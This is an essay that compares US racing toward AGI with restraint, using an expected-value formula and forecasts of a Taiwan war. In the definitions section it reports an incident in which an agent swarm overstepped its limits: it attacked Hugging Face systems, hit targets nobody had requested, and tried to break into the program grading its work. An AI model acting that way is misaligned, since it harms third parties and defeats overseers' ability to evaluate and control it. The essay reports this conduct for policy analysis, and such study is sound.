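# How the choice between racing China to AGI and restraint depends on a few probabilities

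## Racing, restraint and the dangers each is meant to avert

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and American officials, company heads and researchers disagree about how fast the United States should develop it. Some want the country to reach artificial general intelligence before China does. Others want it to slow down, alone or together with China, because they fear a war between the two countries or AI that nobody can control. Each policy may lower some dangers and raise others, so the choice depends on how large those effects are, though people in both camps often treat a single consideration as decisive. Five quantities matter most: how much racing changes the chance of a war over Taiwan, how likely such a war is to turn nuclear, how much racing raises the risk that AI escapes human control, how far ahead the United States is, and how much worse the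 world would be if China led instead.

### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) here means AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that matters to an economy or an army. A system that could replace a bank's analysts, a drug company's chemists and a general's planning staff would qualify, but one that only wrote software, however well, would not. Some writers use a stricter definition. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), for example, requires a system to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *Superintelligence* means AI that greatly exceeds human performance. The word may not have this meaning in recent news, because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI of any kind.

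*Racing* means putting speed first, and giving up some caution, to reach AGI before a rival. A government races if, for example, it waives three months of safety tests on a new model because a foreign laboratory is close behind. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a racing state prioritizes avoiding rules that would slow its own developers and trying to slow its competitor's developers. Only the first priority distinguishes racing from restraint, because a country can hold its own companies back and still refuse to sell chips to its rival, as some advocates of slowing down want.

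*Restraint* means deliberately slowing or capping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. It is *unilateral* if one state does it alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) considers limits on the computing power that American companies may use, or on their use of AI to automate AI research. Either would be unilateral restraint if Washington imposed it without waiting for Beijing. A rule that made companies test finished models for longer before release would not be restraint, because capabilities would keep growing inside the laboratories.

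Restraint is *mutual* if both sides slow down and each can check that the other has. For instance, both governments might cap the size of training runs and let each other's inspectors into their data centres. Without inspections, a government that doubted the other's promise to slow down would face much the same decision as one acting alone.

An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it acts as its designers or users intend. *Misalignment* is a failure to do so. In a small example from July 2026, a swarm of agents built by OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but nobody was hurt. Dario Amodei, who heads the rival developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. In a *misalignment catastrophe*, humans would permanently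 lose control to AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A state would have one if its AI could disable every other country's nuclear forces before they could respond. The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 fell well short of this, since the Soviet Union kept control of Eastern Europe throughout and then built its own bomb.

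### What each policy is for

Supporters of racing fear that a Chinese government with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to entrench authoritarian rule, at home and perhaps everywhere, with no rival able to reverse it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the argument for racing as resting on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it gives a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that these ideas took hold among officials during the Biden administration and helped shape a policy of denying China advanced chips. The article presents the race as a story that AI companies pushed while seeking military contracts and lighter regulation, and that may be wrong about what Beijing wants from AI. The companies'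 motives are a reason for suspicion, but they don't show whether the assumptions are true.

Supporters of restraint want to prevent loss of control and war. They argue that developers who hurry will build powerful systems before they know how to align them. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the problem from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Some supporters of racing reply that alignment research needs ever more capable models to study, so slowing the models slows the research as well. The fear of war follows from the racers' own premise that AGI gives a decisive strategic advantage, because a government that sees its rival about to build it would then have a reason to attack first. Anyone who doubts that premise should therefore worry less about both losing the race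 and this cause of war.

Why would two countries race if both would be safer holding back? Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. They score the outcomes for each country:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3 each | United States 0, China 4 |
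| **United States races** | United States 4, China 0 | 2 each |

Only the order of the numbers matters. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China, so each ends up with 2 when both could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this picture to reject it. They think racing is far more dangerous than the scores imply, and that one country's choice can influence the other's. Whoever is right, the table shows why unilateral and mutual restraint need separate treatment. A country that holds back alone risks its worst outcome, but both countries do better if they both hold back than if they both race.

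### Why Taiwan enters the comparison

Taiwan is a self-governing island off the Chinese coast. Its factories, above all those of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and American AI depends on them. In *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sherry Hsiao notes that chip designer Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 supply-chain partners on the island, and that OpenAI turned to TSMC to manufacture its first in-house chip. President Trump expects the United States to account for half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term. Hsiao doubts that new American plants, which face shortages of labour and water, will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage.

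China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese state media reported that Xi Jinping had warned him of conflict if the two countries mishandled the issue of Taiwan. No treaty obliges the United States to defend the island, but it sells Taiwan arms and has long deliberately left open whether it would fight. A Chinese attack could bring two nuclear powers into direct combat and cut off the supply of hardware that American AI runs on.

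Chips may not be what would make China attack Taiwan. Hsiao argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance much more for Washington than for Beijing, whose claim to the island is older than the AI industry and does not depend on economic benefit. Chinese regulators are considering a ban on local companies using foreign chip factories, including TSMC's, which would make little sense if the government meant to seize TSMC's factories for their output. If Hsiao is right, a war over Taiwan could come whether or not the United States races. A comparison of racing and restraint should then count against racing only the risk of war that it adds, for instance by giving Beijing a new reason to act before it falls too far behind.

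### Policy in late 2026

In its July 2025 *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI and offers a roadmap for winning it. Trump was blunter in November 2026, when he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

The best-known call to slow down came from inside the industry. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI companies must reduce the pace at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as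 far as anyone could verify compliance. He said that pacing does not mean halting. He also warned, in a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. So his case for restraint, too, depends on the size of the American lead.

Trump rejected the idea within days. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees leadership in AI as a contest with China and that Congress was too divided to act on its own. But on 25 September, during a state visit by Xi, the White House announced a standing dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements,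 which match closely except that the Chinese statement uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI". Neither statement limits what either country may build, so the agreement falls short of mutual restraint.

The two leaders went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this appears in no written statement from the talks. Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when they would apply. The competition continued. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to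 advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, and Bessent said the agreement on military AI would not affect the contest for supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, pace the frontier, and set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, according to a passage of the essay reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).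 Hours after the essay appeared, the heads of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). These are choices and proposals by companies, and a delay at one laboratory leaves its competitors free to carry on. Some politicians want far more restraint. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A six-week delay and a ban are both forms of restraint, but a ban would reduce the United States' lead far more.

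### How to tell which disagreements matter

People who disagree about racing disagree about many things, but only some of those disagreements affect what the United States should do. A household decision shows how to find them.

A couple owns a house that would cost $300,000 to rebuild. Fire insurance costs $900 a year, and they estimate a 0.2 per cent chance each year that the house will burn down. The *expected value* of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Without insurance, their expected loss is 0.002 × $300,000, or $600 a year. With insurance, they lose $900 a year for certain, so judged by money alone, they should not buy it.

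They are unsure of their figures, however, so they do a *sensitivity analysis*, varying the inputs over their plausible ranges to see whether the verdict changes. If rebuilding costs between $250,000 and $350,000, the expected loss is between $500 and $700, and insurance remains a bad buy. If the chance of fire could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, the expected loss runs from $300 to $1,500. The verdict changes at 0.3 per cent, where the expected loss (0.003 × $300,000) equals the $900 premium. This 0.3 per cent is the *break-even value* of the chance of fire, the point at which the two choices come out equal with the other inputs held fixed.

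Suppose the wife believes the chance of fire is 0.2 per cent and the husband, who distrusts the old wiring, believes it is 0.5 per cent. The break-even value lies between their estimates, so the chance of fire is a *crux*, an input that people disagree about, where settling the disagreement would change the verdict. It might therefore be worth paying an electrician to inspect the wiring, but settling a disagreement about the price of bricks would not change the verdict.

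A disagreement can stop being a crux when another input changes. A family whose home burns down loses more than its price. If the couple agree that losing their home would be twice as bad as losing its price, the loss counts as $600,000 and the break-even chance drops to 0.15 per cent. Both of their estimates are now above that, so they should insure no matter who is right about the wiring.

The debate about AI often lacks a break-even value where one is most needed. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should extend its lead over China first and slow down afterwards, but none of them had a clear answer when asked how large a lead would be enough. Without such a number, no lead ever counts as large enough, so following their advice would mean never slowing down.

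The insurance comparison is too simple in one respect, because buying insurance does not make a fire less likely, whereas racing and restraint may change the chances of the disasters themselves. The choice is therefore more like deciding whether to rewire the house. If new wiring cuts the yearly chance of fire from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent, it saves 0.003 × $300,000, or $900 a year on average. The remaining 0.2 per cent does not affect the decision, because that risk exists with or without the new wiring. Likewise, a war over Taiwan that would happen under both policies does not affect the choice between them.

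## A formula for comparing the two policies

The insurance decision involved one danger and one price, but the choice between racing and restraint affects the chance of war, the chance that AI escapes human control, and the chance that the United States leads. The formula below combines these chances into one score for each policy. It is an illustration devised for this comparison, not a finding from the literature.

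### Building the formula

In the formula, a safe outcome with the United States in the lead has a value of 1, and a misalignment catastrophe has a value of 0. Other outcomes fall in between. An outcome worth 0.6 is as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the safe American-led outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the catastrophe.

Suppose at first that misalignment is the only danger, and call its probability *m*. A policy then yields 1 with probability 1 − *m* and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 1 − *m*. If *m* is 20 per cent, the expected value is 0.8.

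China might lead instead. Let *q* be the chance that the United States leads. Let *g*, the *value gap*, be the share of a safe American-led outcome's value that the world loses if China leads. If g is 0.4, a safe Chinese-led outcome is worth 0.6. China leads with probability 1 − q, so the average loss is (1 − q) × g, and the value of the policy becomes (1 − m) × (1 − (1 − q) × g). The two parts multiply because who leads matters only if humans are still in control.

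Finally, there may be a war over Taiwan, with chance *w*. How much it would cost depends largely on whether it turns nuclear. Let *e* be the chance that it does, *Lc* the share of value that a conventional war destroys and *Ln* the share that a nuclear war destroys. The average loss from a war is then

L = (1 − e) × Lc + e × Ln

and the whole formula is

value of a policy = (1 − w × L) × (1 − m) × (1 − (1 − q) × g).

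### The base case

The same inputs will serve throughout. Three of them differ between the policies:

| | Racing | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war (w) | 15% | 10% |
| Chance of misalignment catastrophe (m) | 20% | 15% |
| Chance that the United States leads (q) | 90% | 70% |

The other numbers are the same for both. The value gap is 0.4, and one war in ten turns nuclear. A conventional war destroys 1 per cent of the value and a nuclear war destroys 25 per cent. The average loss from a war is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.034, and nuclear war accounts for almost three-quarters of it.

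Racing scores (1 − 0.15 × 0.034) × (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.10 × 0.4), which is 0.9949 × 0.80 × 0.96, or 0.764. Restraint scores (1 − 0.10 × 0.034) × (1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.30 × 0.4), which is 0.9966 × 0.85 × 0.88, or 0.745. Racing scores higher by 0.019, which on this scale is equivalent to turning a catastrophe into the best outcome about one time in fifty.

These inputs were chosen to make the two policies come out almost equal, so that a small change in any of them shows in the result. They are not estimates, so racing's narrow win is no evidence that the United States should race.

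Restraint still carries a substantial risk in this formula because AI that arrives slowly can also be misaligned. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the winning country races and none if it pauses completely.

Models also differ in how they treat war. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report on AI chips that could prove how their owners use them, gives a similar formula for a country tempted to break an AI agreement. It multiplies the value of winning the race by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the chance of winning. Destructive war between the racing powers counts as a catastrophe, so it scores 0, the same as losing control to AI. If every war over Taiwan were that bad, restraint would score 0.673 in the base case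 and racing would score 0.653. That is why the formula above gives war its own, smaller loss.

### A rule of thumb

When losses are small, multiplying gives nearly the same answer as subtracting. For example, 0.95 × 0.98 is 0.931, and 1 − 0.05 − 0.02 is 0.93. So the value of a policy is roughly

1 − w × L − m − (1 − q) × g.

Now subtract restraint's value from racing's. The 1s cancel, and only the differences between the policies remain. Call the chance of war under racing minus its chance under restraint the *war difference*, and define the *misalignment difference* in the same way. Racing wins, roughly, when

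g × the gain in q > misalignment difference + L × war difference.

In the base case, the left side is 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.08, and the right side is 0.05 + 0.034 × 0.05, or 0.0517. The war and misalignment differences are both five percentage points, but war contributes only 0.0017 of the right side. About 29 extra percentage points of war risk count as much as one extra point of misalignment risk. If a war would do more lasting damage than assumed here, L should be higher, and doubling L would halve the 29 points.

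The rule puts racing ahead by 0.028, but the formula puts it ahead by only 0.019. The rule overstates the case for racing because it counts the benefit of an American lead even in worlds ruined by a misalignment catastrophe. This usually doesn't change which policy comes out ahead, but it can when the two are close. If racing's misalignment risk were 22 per cent instead of 20, the rule would still favour racing, by 0.08 to 0.0717, while the full formula would favour restraint, by 0.7455 to 0.7450. The rule is useful for seeing which inputs matter, but close decisions need the full formula.

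### Why differences matter more than levels

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic destroys civilization, whatever the United States does about AI. Both scores fall by a tenth, to 0.688 and 0.671, and racing still scores higher. A danger that is equally likely under both policies multiplies both scores by the same number, so it cannot change which is higher. The risk of a war that would happen under either policy also has almost no effect on the comparison. Adding 20 percentage points of war risk to both policies would shrink racing's advantage by only about 0.0001.

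Even a high risk that AI will escape human control is therefore an argument against racing only if American racing raises that risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the objection that if China is racing, American racing adds only a little to the danger. They take no position on what the United States should do if China were certain to race, but they think American restraint would make China less likely to do so. If they are right, estimates that hold China's behaviour fixed understate how much American racing raises the risk of misalignment.

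Supporters of racing can make the same mistake about China if they reject a policy because a Chinese-led world would be bad, even though the policy hardly affects who leads. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the rules that American safety advocates have proposed would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model and cut a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. Suppose this lowered the chance of an American lead by one percentage point. Even someone who considered Chinese leadership as bad as a misalignment catastrophe (a value gap of 1) should accept the rules if they cut the risk of that catastrophe by more than about one percentage point.

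The same five-point difference in misalignment risk can favour restraint when the overall risk is higher. If the risk is 60 per cent under racing and 55 per cent under restraint, restraint scores higher, by 0.395 to 0.382. Racing then lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 45 to 40 per cent, a loss of one-ninth, whereas a drop from 85 to 80 per cent is a loss of only one-seventeenth. A lead is also worth less if humans will probably lose control anyway. Pessimists about alignment therefore have a stronger reason for restraint than optimists do, even when both agree on how many points of risk racing adds.

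### When the dangers are connected

Multiplying the three parts of the formula assumes that war, misalignment and the identity of the leader are independent, meaning that learning about one would not change the probabilities of the others. They are probably not fully independent.

Suppose first that war and misalignment tend to occur together, while the overall chance of each stays the same. In the extreme case, war happens only in worlds that a misalignment catastrophe would ruin anyway, so it does no additional harm. Racing then scores 0.768 and restraint 0.748. Racing's advantage grows slightly, from 0.019 to 0.020, because war is more likely under racing, so racing gains more when war does no additional harm.

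The effect is larger, and in the opposite direction, if war *causes* misalignment. A government at war might skip safety tests that it would insist on in peacetime. Suppose that the base-case risks of 20 and 15 per cent apply only in peace, and that war adds 20 percentage points to either. Racing makes war more likely, so its misalignment risk rises more than that of restraint. Racing now scores 0.736 against 0.728 for restraint, and its advantage falls by more than half. So before correcting for a link between the two dangers, one has to know whether the estimate of misalignment risk already includes the risk in wartime.

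Who builds AGI may also affect how safe it is. *An AI race with China can be better than not racing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the value of a race by drawing the inputs at random many times and averaging the results. It puts the average risk of an existential catastrophe at 10 per cent if the United States wins and 20 per cent if China does. In the formula here, m has to average over both possibilities. If Chinese-built AGI is more dangerous, a policy that makes a Chinese lead more likely should have a higher m, which strengthens the case for racing.

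The post gives racing an average value of 0.754 and not racing 0.722, but its model treats the two countries' AGI arrival dates as independent, an assumption that is easy to overlook. Although it puts China only about a year behind, it draws each country's date separately from a range spanning decades, so some draws make AGI easy to build in one country and hard in the other. On the model's average inputs, the result for racing implies that the United States wins only about 53 per cent of the time. A commenter suggested setting China's date to the American date plus a year, give or take another year. The United States would then win about 84 per cent of the time, and the value of racing would rise to roughly 0.82.

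The formula leaves out some dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several besides misaligned takeover and war. Whoever controls an obedient AGI could use it to seize power. People could gradually hand over so much to AI that they no longer run their own societies, even if every system does as its user asks. Or a series of AI-driven shocks could weaken institutions until they collapse. They argue that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so doubting one gives little reason to doubt the rest. Evidence against one danger may even be evidence for another. If AI turns out to be easy to control, for instance, takeover by AI becomes less likely but misuse by its owners becomes more likely. If racing made such disasters three percentage points more likely, and they were as bad as a misalignment catastrophe, racing's score would fall to 0.741, below restraint's.

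### When the choice is not final

In the formula, the United States chooses once. It could instead slow down for a while, learn something, and speed up again.

Suppose that alignment is equally likely to prove easy or hard. If it is easy, the risk is 5 per cent under either policy. If it is hard, the risk is 35 per cent under racing and 25 per cent under restraint. The average risk is still 20 per cent under racing and 15 per cent under restraint, so a government that must choose without knowing which is true should race, for an expected score of 0.764. A government that found out first would race if alignment were easy, scoring 0.907, and hold back if it were hard, scoring 0.658, for an average of 0.783. Finding out in time therefore raises the expected score by about 0.018, almost as much as the difference between racing and restraint in the base case.

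The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models a more realistic version of this. A developer has an AGI-capable system but doesn't know how dangerous it is. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, the developer tests the system and decides whether to launch or keep working. A dangerous system is more likely to fail each test. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, so there is no fixed launch date. Bostrom points out that tests help only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

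In his models, the best choice is often a third policy of moving quickly until AGI is technically possible, then pausing before deploying it. He argues that safety work should go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. If this policy combined racing's chance of leading with restraint's misalignment risk, it would score 0.812 in the base case, higher than either racing or restraint. That score is a best case, because a country can pause without being overtaken only if its rival is far enough behind.

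China can change course too. The formula has no separate input for its response, so the values chosen for w, m and q must already account for it. Game-theoretic models include the response explicitly but simplify in other ways. Roussel and colleagues, for instance, acknowledge that each country in their model chooses only once, and only between racing and a full pause.

### Whose losses count, and on what scale

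A catastrophe that might kill everyone may deserve a score below 0, but using one need not change the verdict. Roussel and colleagues score a safe win as 1, a safe loss as 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and loss of control as −C, where C can be greater than 1. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise subtracts the damage from a catastrophe from the winner's expected gains. If we rescale the scores of Roussel and colleagues to run from 0 to 1, the value gap, which is the difference between winning and losing safely, shrinks from W to W ÷ (1 + C). In a winner-takes-all contest, where W is 1, a C of 1.5 gives a value gap of 0.4, as in the base case, and a C of 9 gives 0.1.

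Someone who thinks extinction is vastly worse than Chinese leadership should therefore choose a small value gap, g, and leave catastrophe at 0. For simplicity, Aarne and Petrie instead score defeat by a rival the same as catastrophe, which means g = 1. Racing would then score well above restraint in the base case, 0.716 to 0.593. They call the assumption unrealistic because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI.

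Whether to count future generations is a harder question. Bostrom considers the case where only people now alive matter. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it, because it could cure ageing. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life even at a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years. This calculation compares launching now with never launching, but racing and restraint could both lead to superintelligence. Bostrom finds that when waiting makes AI safer, it is often worth delaying, but usually by no more than a few years.

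If only people now alive count, racing has an advantage that the formula leaves out, because some of them would die waiting for superintelligence. About 62 million people die each year, roughly three-quarters of 1 per cent of everyone alive. If restraint delayed a safe superintelligence by two years, and those who died in the meantime lost everything it could have given them, restraint's score would fall to 0.734 and racing's advantage would grow to 0.030. But the value gap may also shrink, since a Chinese-led superintelligence could cure ageing too. With a value gap of 0.2 and the same two-year delay, restraint would score 0.784 and racing 0.780. People who count only those now alive usually conclude that we should hurry, but this follows only if those now alive would also be much worse off under Chinese leadership.

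In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom rejects the whole approach. He argues that most people care about more than their own well-being, and that many care about future generations. He thinks few would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. The formula gives a gamble with everyone's life the same score whether or not they agreed to it.

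## How racing changes the chance and the cost of a war over Taiwan

The base case gives a war over Taiwan a 15 per cent chance if the United States races and a 10 per cent chance if it holds back. The 15 per cent is easy to compare with other estimates, because many people have forecast whether China will attack. The five-point gap is much harder to check, because forecasters have hardly ever asked how American AI policy would change the chance of an attack.

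### Forecasts of an invasion or a blockade

By November 2025, 886 people had answered the question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years* (casens, 2022) on Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions. Their combined forecast gave an invasion before 2028 a 10 per cent chance. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, the price in June 2026 implied a 15.5 per cent chance by the same deadline, according to TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026). A month earlier, dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026) had reported a figure of 7 per cent for 2026 alone. Users of Manifold, who bet play money, gave higher chances. A forum post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, quotes them at 22 per cent for an invasion by the end of 2027, and they stood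 at 32 per cent on Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030*.

Forecasters think China is more likely to blockade Taiwan than to invade it. In Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023), 90 people put the chance of a blockade at 40 per cent before 2030 and 70 per cent before 2035.

| Event | Deadline | Chance | Platform and date |
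|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Before 2027 | 7% | Polymarket, May 2026 |
| Invasion | Before 2028 | 10% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Invasion | Before 2028 | 15.5% | Polymarket, June 2026 |
| Invasion | Before 2028 | 22% | Manifold, 2025–26 |
| Invasion | Before 2030 | 32% | Manifold, May 2025 or later |
| Blockade | Before 2030 | 40% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Blockade | Before 2035 | 70% | Metaculus, November 2025 |

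Metaculus and Polymarket may disagree less than they seem to. Anyone who bets against an invasion has to tie up money until the end of 2027. Suppose a trader thinks the chance of an invasion is 10 per cent and could earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere. In June 2026 they would pay only about 85 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if China does not invade. If every trader thought the same way, the market would show a 15 per cent chance of an invasion even though they all believed the chance was 10 per cent.

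The blockade figures deserve less weight. They had not changed since September 2025, when 86 people had answered on Metaculus, so few forecasters were paying attention. A blockade also might not lead to war, because China might lift it after a few weeks or Taiwan might give in. Here a blockade counts as a war only if it leads to fighting between armed forces. If a quarter of blockades led to fighting, a 40 per cent chance of a blockade would mean a 10 per cent chance of a war that began with one.

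American officials have become less worried about 2027 and more worried about the period after it. ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, wrote in its annual threat assessment in March that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. It also judged that Chinese officials knew an amphibious invasion would be extremely difficult and might well fail, especially if the United States intervened. By October, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), officials thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely because Xi Jinping's purges had set back the army's preparations and Beijing wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. One official expects 2028 to become tense if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which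 champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term.

Some specialists are less reassured. The Washington Times (2026) reported that China experts considered the threat assessment's section on Taiwan faulty. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think-tank, thought an attack unlikely while the purges left only two men, one of them Xi, in charge of the armed forces. But it also raised the possibility that Xi had dismissed his top general, Zhang Youxia, for telling him that an immediate attack was not feasible, in which case the purge would be a warning sign. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed forecasts made between 2013 and 2023. Many experts expected China to use some kind of force within ten years, though not necessarily to invade, but forecasters still rated the overall risk of war as low.

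A reasonable estimate of the chance of war up to about 2030 is 15 per cent, but that would be too low for a period that ran well into the 2030s.

### Why the forecasts leave the war difference open

None of these forecasts depends on whether the United States races, and the causes people name don't include AI. ODNI expects Beijing to consider its army's readiness, Taiwan's politics and whether the United States would fight. Metaculus users voted China's new landing barges, Xi's re-election and Taiwanese domestic politics the most important factors. In the Reuters report that The Straits Times published, officials talked about purges and elections.

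Perhaps AI hardly matters to Beijing's decision, or perhaps people who study Taiwan have not thought much about AI. Either way, their forecasts limit how large the war difference can be. The United States already puts speed first, so the forecasts roughly give the chance of war under racing, and restraint can remove only the part of that risk that comes from racing. If the total is 15 per cent, a war difference of five points means that racing is responsible for a third of it, which is a lot to attribute to a cause that none of these people mentions.

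It would help to ask forecasters how likely a war over Taiwan is if the United States caps its largest training runs by 2028, and how likely it is if the United States does not. But the gap between their answers would not measure how much racing changes the chance of war. Washington is more likely to accept a cap when relations with Beijing are good, and war is less likely then anyway. So forecasters might give a lower chance of war after a cap without believing that the cap reduces it. An estimate of racing's effect has to come from arguments about how racing would affect the decision to fight.

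### Attacking before a rival becomes dominant

The best-known argument is that China might attack to stop the United States from winning the race to AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories and disputed status, more likely to end in war.

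They also give reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the rival's AI programme. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine one attacking the other to stop activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

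Attacking Taiwan would be a poor way for China to stop the United States from winning the race, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running even if TSMC's factories stopped. China would have to attack well before AGI for the shortage to matter, but it would then have little evidence that the United States was about to win. By the time the evidence was clear, it would do better to sabotage the data centres, which could start a war without any invasion of Taiwan. Fear of losing the race is therefore a stronger reason to expect some kind of conflict than to expect a war over Taiwan. This would change if China became convinced early on that computing power would decide the race. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes the scenario *AI 2027* as one in which China's leaders consider invading or blockading the island because the United States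 has so much more computing power.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by the RAND Corporation, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a country with AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal in one strike, so it would not be safe from retaliation. The attacker could never rehearse such a strike, and the defender could respond with decoys, unpredictable movements and other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, China could lose the race and still deter an American attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail could still strike first.

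Restraint would calm this fear only if Beijing could verify it, because American laboratories could announce a cap and keep training in secret. A mutual cap with inspections should therefore lower the risk of war more than a unilateral promise. But if the United States held back while China kept racing and came close to overtaking it, Washington would have its own reason for a preventive attack. This added risk of war would have to be subtracted from the war difference.

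A race could also make a crisis harder to handle, even if neither side wanted war. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments cannot count AI as easily as missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often wrong, so each side might believe it would win. One side might also have secretly broken into the other's networks, so that the victim entered a confrontation without knowing how weak it was. These dangers are easier to connect to Taiwan because they need only a crisis there, and such crises are common. But they come mainly from military AI, which a government could keep developing while it capped the largest civilian models.

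### Cutting China off from chips

China might also become more willing to fight if it had less to lose. If Chinese companies bought most of their best chips from TSMC, a war that wrecked TSMC's factories would damage Chinese AI as well as American AI. Each time Washington blocks those sales, it reduces the damage such a war would do to Chinese AI.

China already seems to be moving in that direction, since its regulators are considering a ban on foreign chip factories. But even with its own chips, China would face lost trade, a damaged navy and possibly a humiliating defeat in a war. ODNI expects a long war with the United States to carry "unprecedented economic costs" for both countries and the rest of the world.

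It is also unclear how much of this effect is due to racing, because Washington could keep the same export controls under restraint. The controls add to the difference in war risk between the two policies only if restraint comes with looser ones, for example as part of a deal with Beijing.

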